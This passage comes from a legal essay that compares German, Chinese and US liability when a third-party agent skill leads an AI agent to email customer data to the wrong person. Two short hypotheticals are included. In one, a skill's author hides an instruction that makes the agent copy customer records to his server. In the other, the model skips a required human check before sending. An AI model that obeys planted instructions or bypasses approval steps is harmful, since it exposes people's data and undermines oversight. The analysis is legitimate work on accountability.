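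A LoRA resembles a skill in that a user makes it, a platform hosts it, and it changes what someone else's model does. But the Ultraman platform also ran the model and produced the pictures, whereas a registry only distributes a folder. The flaw in order-history is also harder to spot than a picture of Ultraman, because it is one plausible line about surnames. A registry would be more likely to be held liable under the precedent if it ran skills for its users or took a share of sales, as Tencent's SkillHub may do now that it has added a payment system.

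The 2026 opinion also makes an AI service provider liable if it fails to act promptly after a victim notifies it that generated content violates their privacy or reputation. In Lv (2026), *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, Si Yanli, a court official, defends this rule by arguing that providers can't foresee what users will type or review each result. The rule suits cases where a chatbot keeps repeating the same slander, but it is nearly useless to Mr Wu because his records had already reached a stranger by the time he could notify anyone.

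### The Chinese exemption for free code

The opinion is more lenient toward people who give code away. If developers or providers supply free, open-source code modules for AI software and publicly explain the modules' functions and security risks, a court may find them not liable when someone else's use of the code causes harm. According to An (2026) in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则*, an article on the court's intellectual-property rules, the drafters reasoned that such people earn nothing from the licence and usually have little control over what others do with the code. "Providers" could well include a registry that offers free downloads.

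The condition about explaining risks may exclude many of them. The lawyer You (2026) compared the licences of several Chinese open-weight models in *最高院出台新规* ("The top court's new rules") and found that those of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 only disclaim responsibility, without explaining the model's purpose or risks. MIT-0 is the same kind of licence. The text of order-history does explain the skill's purpose, and the Texan could probably have met the condition by adding one sentence: "Matches by surname, so never send without checking the address."

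It is also unclear whether the exemption covers a privacy claim. It appears in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so a judge could read it as protecting free code only against claims such as copyright infringement. The court's summary in *以人为本智能向善* (People's Court Daily, 2026) confirms this placement. But even without the exemption, Mr Wu would have to prove that the Texan was at fault, which looks difficult.

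### American law

Anna could sue the developer in Texas, where he lives. A Texas court would apply the law of the place most closely connected with the dispute, which could again be Germany. If the court chose Texas law, she would have two main claims.

The first is negligence. She would have to show that he owed her a duty of care, that he broke it, and that this caused her damage. American judges sometimes test whether a duty was broken with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent under it if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*).

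Suppose that without the staff check the agent misdirects one email in 10,000, and that each mistake costs its victim $5,000. Then *P* × *L* is 50 cents per email. If a check takes 30 seconds and staff earn $24 an hour, *B* is 20 cents, which is less than *P* × *L*. Under the formula, and on these invented figures, the Singapore firm was negligent to leave out the check, but the developer, who included it, was not negligent. If the agent misdirected only one email in 100,000, *P* × *L* would fall to 5 cents and leaving out the check would be reasonable.

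The second is product liability, which in most states applies to people in the business of selling a product. The developer sold nothing, and the text of a skill may not be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia to decide what to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It also remarked that software that fails to do its job might be a product. Order-history is text, like the mushroom book, but it is used much as software is. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app, but not over the ideas it expressed.

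If the Singapore firm had taken the skill from an American registry, the registry would have relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law would probably defeat a claim that the registry should have removed the skill. The outcome is less clear if the registry recommended order-history in its search results or labelled it "benign", since a label is the registry's own statement. Courts disagree about whether the law covers recommendations, and they have not settled whether it protects an AI company from claims over what its own model generates.

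One way around the immunity is to sue over a product's design. Zhao notes that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram. Zhao adds that the United States has no national standard for such cases, so a registry could win in one state and lose in another.

### Paying the whole or a share

The three legal systems also differ in how much each defendant pays. Suppose the loss is €1,000 and a court finds the Singapore firm 60 percent responsible, the shop 30 percent and the developer 10 percent.

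| Law | From the firm alone | From the shop alone | From the developer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Chinese | €600 | €300 | €100 |
| Texan | €1,000 | €300 | €100 |

Under German law, each party liable for the same damage owes the victim the full amount, and the parties divide the cost among themselves later. In China, people who separately contribute to one harm normally pay only their own shares. The law professor Shen Weixing describes this rule for cars with driver assistance in CCTV News' *新闻1+1* (2026), adding that they pay equal shares if nobody can tell the contributions apart. In Texas, a defendant pays the full amount only if it is more than half responsible.

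If the firm in Singapore has disappeared, Anna can still collect the full €1,000 from the shop under German law, while Mr Wu would get €300 from the shop under Chinese law.

### If the skill was malicious, or the model misread it

Now suppose the Texan had hidden an instruction in the skill to copy customer records to his own server. He would be liable almost anywhere, and no exemption for free software would protect him, but he would probably have used a false name. The Singapore firm would look more careless than before, because it edited the file and should have noticed the instruction. The registry could be liable if it had ignored warnings about the skill, and its screening records would become important evidence. A criminal's involvement alone would not excuse the shop. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a controller whose systems are hacked must still prove that it was not responsible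 for the damage.

In the other variation, the skill is sound. It matches people by customer number and requires a staff check, and the Singapore firm leaves it unchanged. The model skips the check and picks the wrong customer. The developer and the registry did nothing wrong. The model maker is closest to the cause, but it gave the weights away and never knew the shop existed. The next party to consider is whoever paired that model with that skill. Weak models often fail to follow requirements that a skill states plainly, so a shop that picked a small model to save money could have foreseen the problem. The Singapore firm could have prevented it by having the harness block every email until a person approved it, instead of relying on the model to request the check.

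| Party | Careless edit | Malicious skill | Sound skill, misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Probably not liable | Liable, if anyone can find him | Not liable |
| Registry | Probably not liable | Liable if it ignored warnings | Not liable |
| Singapore firm | Most at fault | Liable if a reasonable review would have found the instruction | Liable if it should have enforced the check |
| Model maker | Not liable | Probably not liable | Possibly at fault, but hard to sue |
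| Berlin shop | Liable unless it proves otherwise | Liable unless it proves otherwise | Liable unless it proves otherwise |

The shop's position is nearly the same in all three cases, which helps Anna because she can't know at first which one happened. The evidence is in the shop's logs and the firm's editing history. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose such evidence once the claimant has shown a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The Chinese opinion has a milder rule. According to Cheng's (2026) Beijing News commentary, *最高法为AI划红线*, if a party withholds evidence without good reason, the court may accept the other side's account of what it contains.

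### Control, foresight, profit and ability to pay

These rules reflect four competing principles. Judge Li Jian of the Supreme People's Court, whom Cheng quotes, defends the principle of control, under which responsibility should match a party's ability to control the risk, along with its duty of care. This is fair to the Texan, who could do nothing about a copy in Singapore. But a company can give up control on purpose. A model maker that publishes its weights can never withdraw them, so under this principle it bears less responsibility than a competitor that kept its model on its own servers and could have fixed the fault.

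Zhou Guangquan (2026), in *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, treats foresight as the condition for any duty to avoid harm. He writes about criminal negligence, but the idea applies here too. He thinks developers must foresee a low-level danger that is hard to specify, and then build in reasonable safeguards. They need not foresee the particular accident, but a vague unease is not enough. The Singapore firm could easily have foreseen that some emails would go astray, though it could not have foreseen Anna's case. Foresight works badly as a test if judges ask only what a party actually knew, because a registry that never reads its skills would then be safer from liability than one that does.

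The Supreme People's Court's judicial committee supports the profit principle. The People's Court Daily quotes it as saying that judges should curb the profit drive of AI developers and providers so that they take more responsibility for safety. The Chinese and European exemptions for free software apply the same principle by reducing the responsibility of those who don't profit. Shen defends the Chinese exemption on the grounds that free code helps the whole industry and that the people who write it cannot control its later development. But the lack of a charge is a poor guide to who profits when a large company gives software away to sell something else.

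Justice Roger Traynor of California gave the classic defence of ability to pay in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He argued that an injury can ruin the victim, whereas the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over its customers. Strict product liability grew partly from this argument. But if ability to pay were the only test, Anna would pursue the registry or the model maker if either belonged to a rich company, even though they did the least wrong. Such companies might then stop hosting or publishing anything for free.

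In Anna's case, control, foresight and profit are all reasons to hold the Singapore firm liable. Only the ability to pay favors choosing someone else, mostly because the firm is abroad and may have plenty of money that she can't reach. The simplest remedy would be to require foreign sellers of agent products to appoint an insured representative in the EU. Anna could then sue the party most at fault, and no one would have to stretch the law to cover the Texan.

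### When nobody is left to sue

Anna has a practical defendant only because a solvent German company used the agent. If the shop goes bankrupt, she is left with a firm in Singapore, where the courts may not enforce her judgment, a developer who did little wrong, and two Chinese companies that German law may not reach. The Product Liability Directive allows but does not require EU countries to set up compensation schemes for people in this position. This provision covers only the kinds of damage in the directive, so an ordinary leak would not count.

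Anna would also struggle if the agent's user were a private person. Suppose a neighbour uses order-history at home to organise a birthday party and accidentally emails her medical details to all the guests. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities. She could sue the neighbour for carelessness, but he may have no money and no insurance for this, and everyone else in the chain supplied their part for free.

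A small claim may not be worth pursuing even when the defendant is rich and easy to find. Hardly anyone would hire lawyers in both Berlin and Singapore to recover a few hundred euros. EU law lets approved consumer associations sue on behalf of many people at once. That would help if the agent had leaked 50,000 records, but it does little for one person whose email went to someone else with the same surname.
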